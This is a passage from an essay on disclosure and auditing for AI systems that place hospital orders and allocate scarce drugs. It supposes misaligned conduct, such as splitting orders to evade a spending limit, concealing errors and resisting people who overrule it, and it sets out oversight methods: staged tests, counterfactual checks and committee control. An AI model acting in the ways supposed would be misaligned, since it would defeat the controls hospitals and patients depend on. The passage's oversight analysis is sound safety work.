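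Since nobody sees these orders in advance, the disclosure has to include the system's attitude to its limits. The auditor should find out whether it would split a £12,000 order into three to avoid the £5,000 rule, whether it believes anyone checks small orders, and whether it would tell staff about a mistake. She and the chief pharmacist should see the detailed findings. Ward staff need to know only that an AI system places the orders, what its limits are and whom to call when a medicine is missing.

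To check the findings, the auditor can read a random sample of orders, search the complete record for split orders, and stage situations in which the system would gain by breaking a rule. Ordinary payment software should enforce the limits. The hospital can keep the staged tests and its suppliers' confidential prices from everyone who doesn't need them. A full explanation of the network is still unnecessary. After an update, the auditor should repeat the checks before the system gets its spending powers back.

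A regional health authority might go further and have the system share out a scarce drug. Suppose two hospitals each need 100 doses and the region has only 100. The drug would save 30 of the 100 patients at hospital A but only 20 of the 100 at hospital B. Sending every dose to A would save 30 people on average. Dividing the doses equally would save 25 but give patients at both hospitals a chance. Reasonable people disagree about which is right, so the public should know which the system aims for and be able to object before it starts.

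The authority also needs to know whether the system gives a life the same weight in every town, what it believes about the drug's effects on patients rarely included in trials, and whether it thinks some hospitals exaggerate their needs. The authority needs evidence, too, about aims that might not show in an ordinary week, such as concealing errors, resisting people who overrule it, making the region dependent on it or favouring a manufacturer.

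The public should get the system's priorities, its tested performance, the error rates of the inspections, and a list of what the authority is withholding and why. Each hospital should also get an explanation of its own share, including what would have changed it, so that doctors can answer their patients' questions. Independent inspectors should be able to examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the records of use.

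The authority can withhold patients' records, the weights and the unused test questions from the public. It can also withhold the exact method by which the system detects exaggerated requests, because a hospital that knew the method could inflate its requests to just below the level the system flags. Even the inspectors don't need an account of every mechanism in the network or a list of its beliefs about unrelated subjects.

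To check the disclosure, the inspectors could run the system on past shortages they choose and see whether its allocations match its stated priorities. They could change one fact at a time, such as the name of a town, to see whether the allocation changes when it shouldn't. They should examine the system's activations as well as its answers, combine methods that tend to miss different faults, and keep checking real allocations once the system is in use. They should repeat the relevant checks whenever the developer updates the system or the authority gives it a new drug to allocate.

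Given the error rates of present methods, the inspectors probably couldn't rule out the dangerous aims with enough confidence when a bad allocation could kill hundreds of people. The authority should then refuse to let the system allocate the drug on its own, but it could still have the system propose allocations to a committee. The committee could make the decisions, keep a tenth of the doses in reserve and send out the rest one day's supply at a time, so that it could correct a bad allocation before most of the doses had gone. The inspectors would then need to establish less about the system's aims, as long as the committee was willing to reject the system's proposals.
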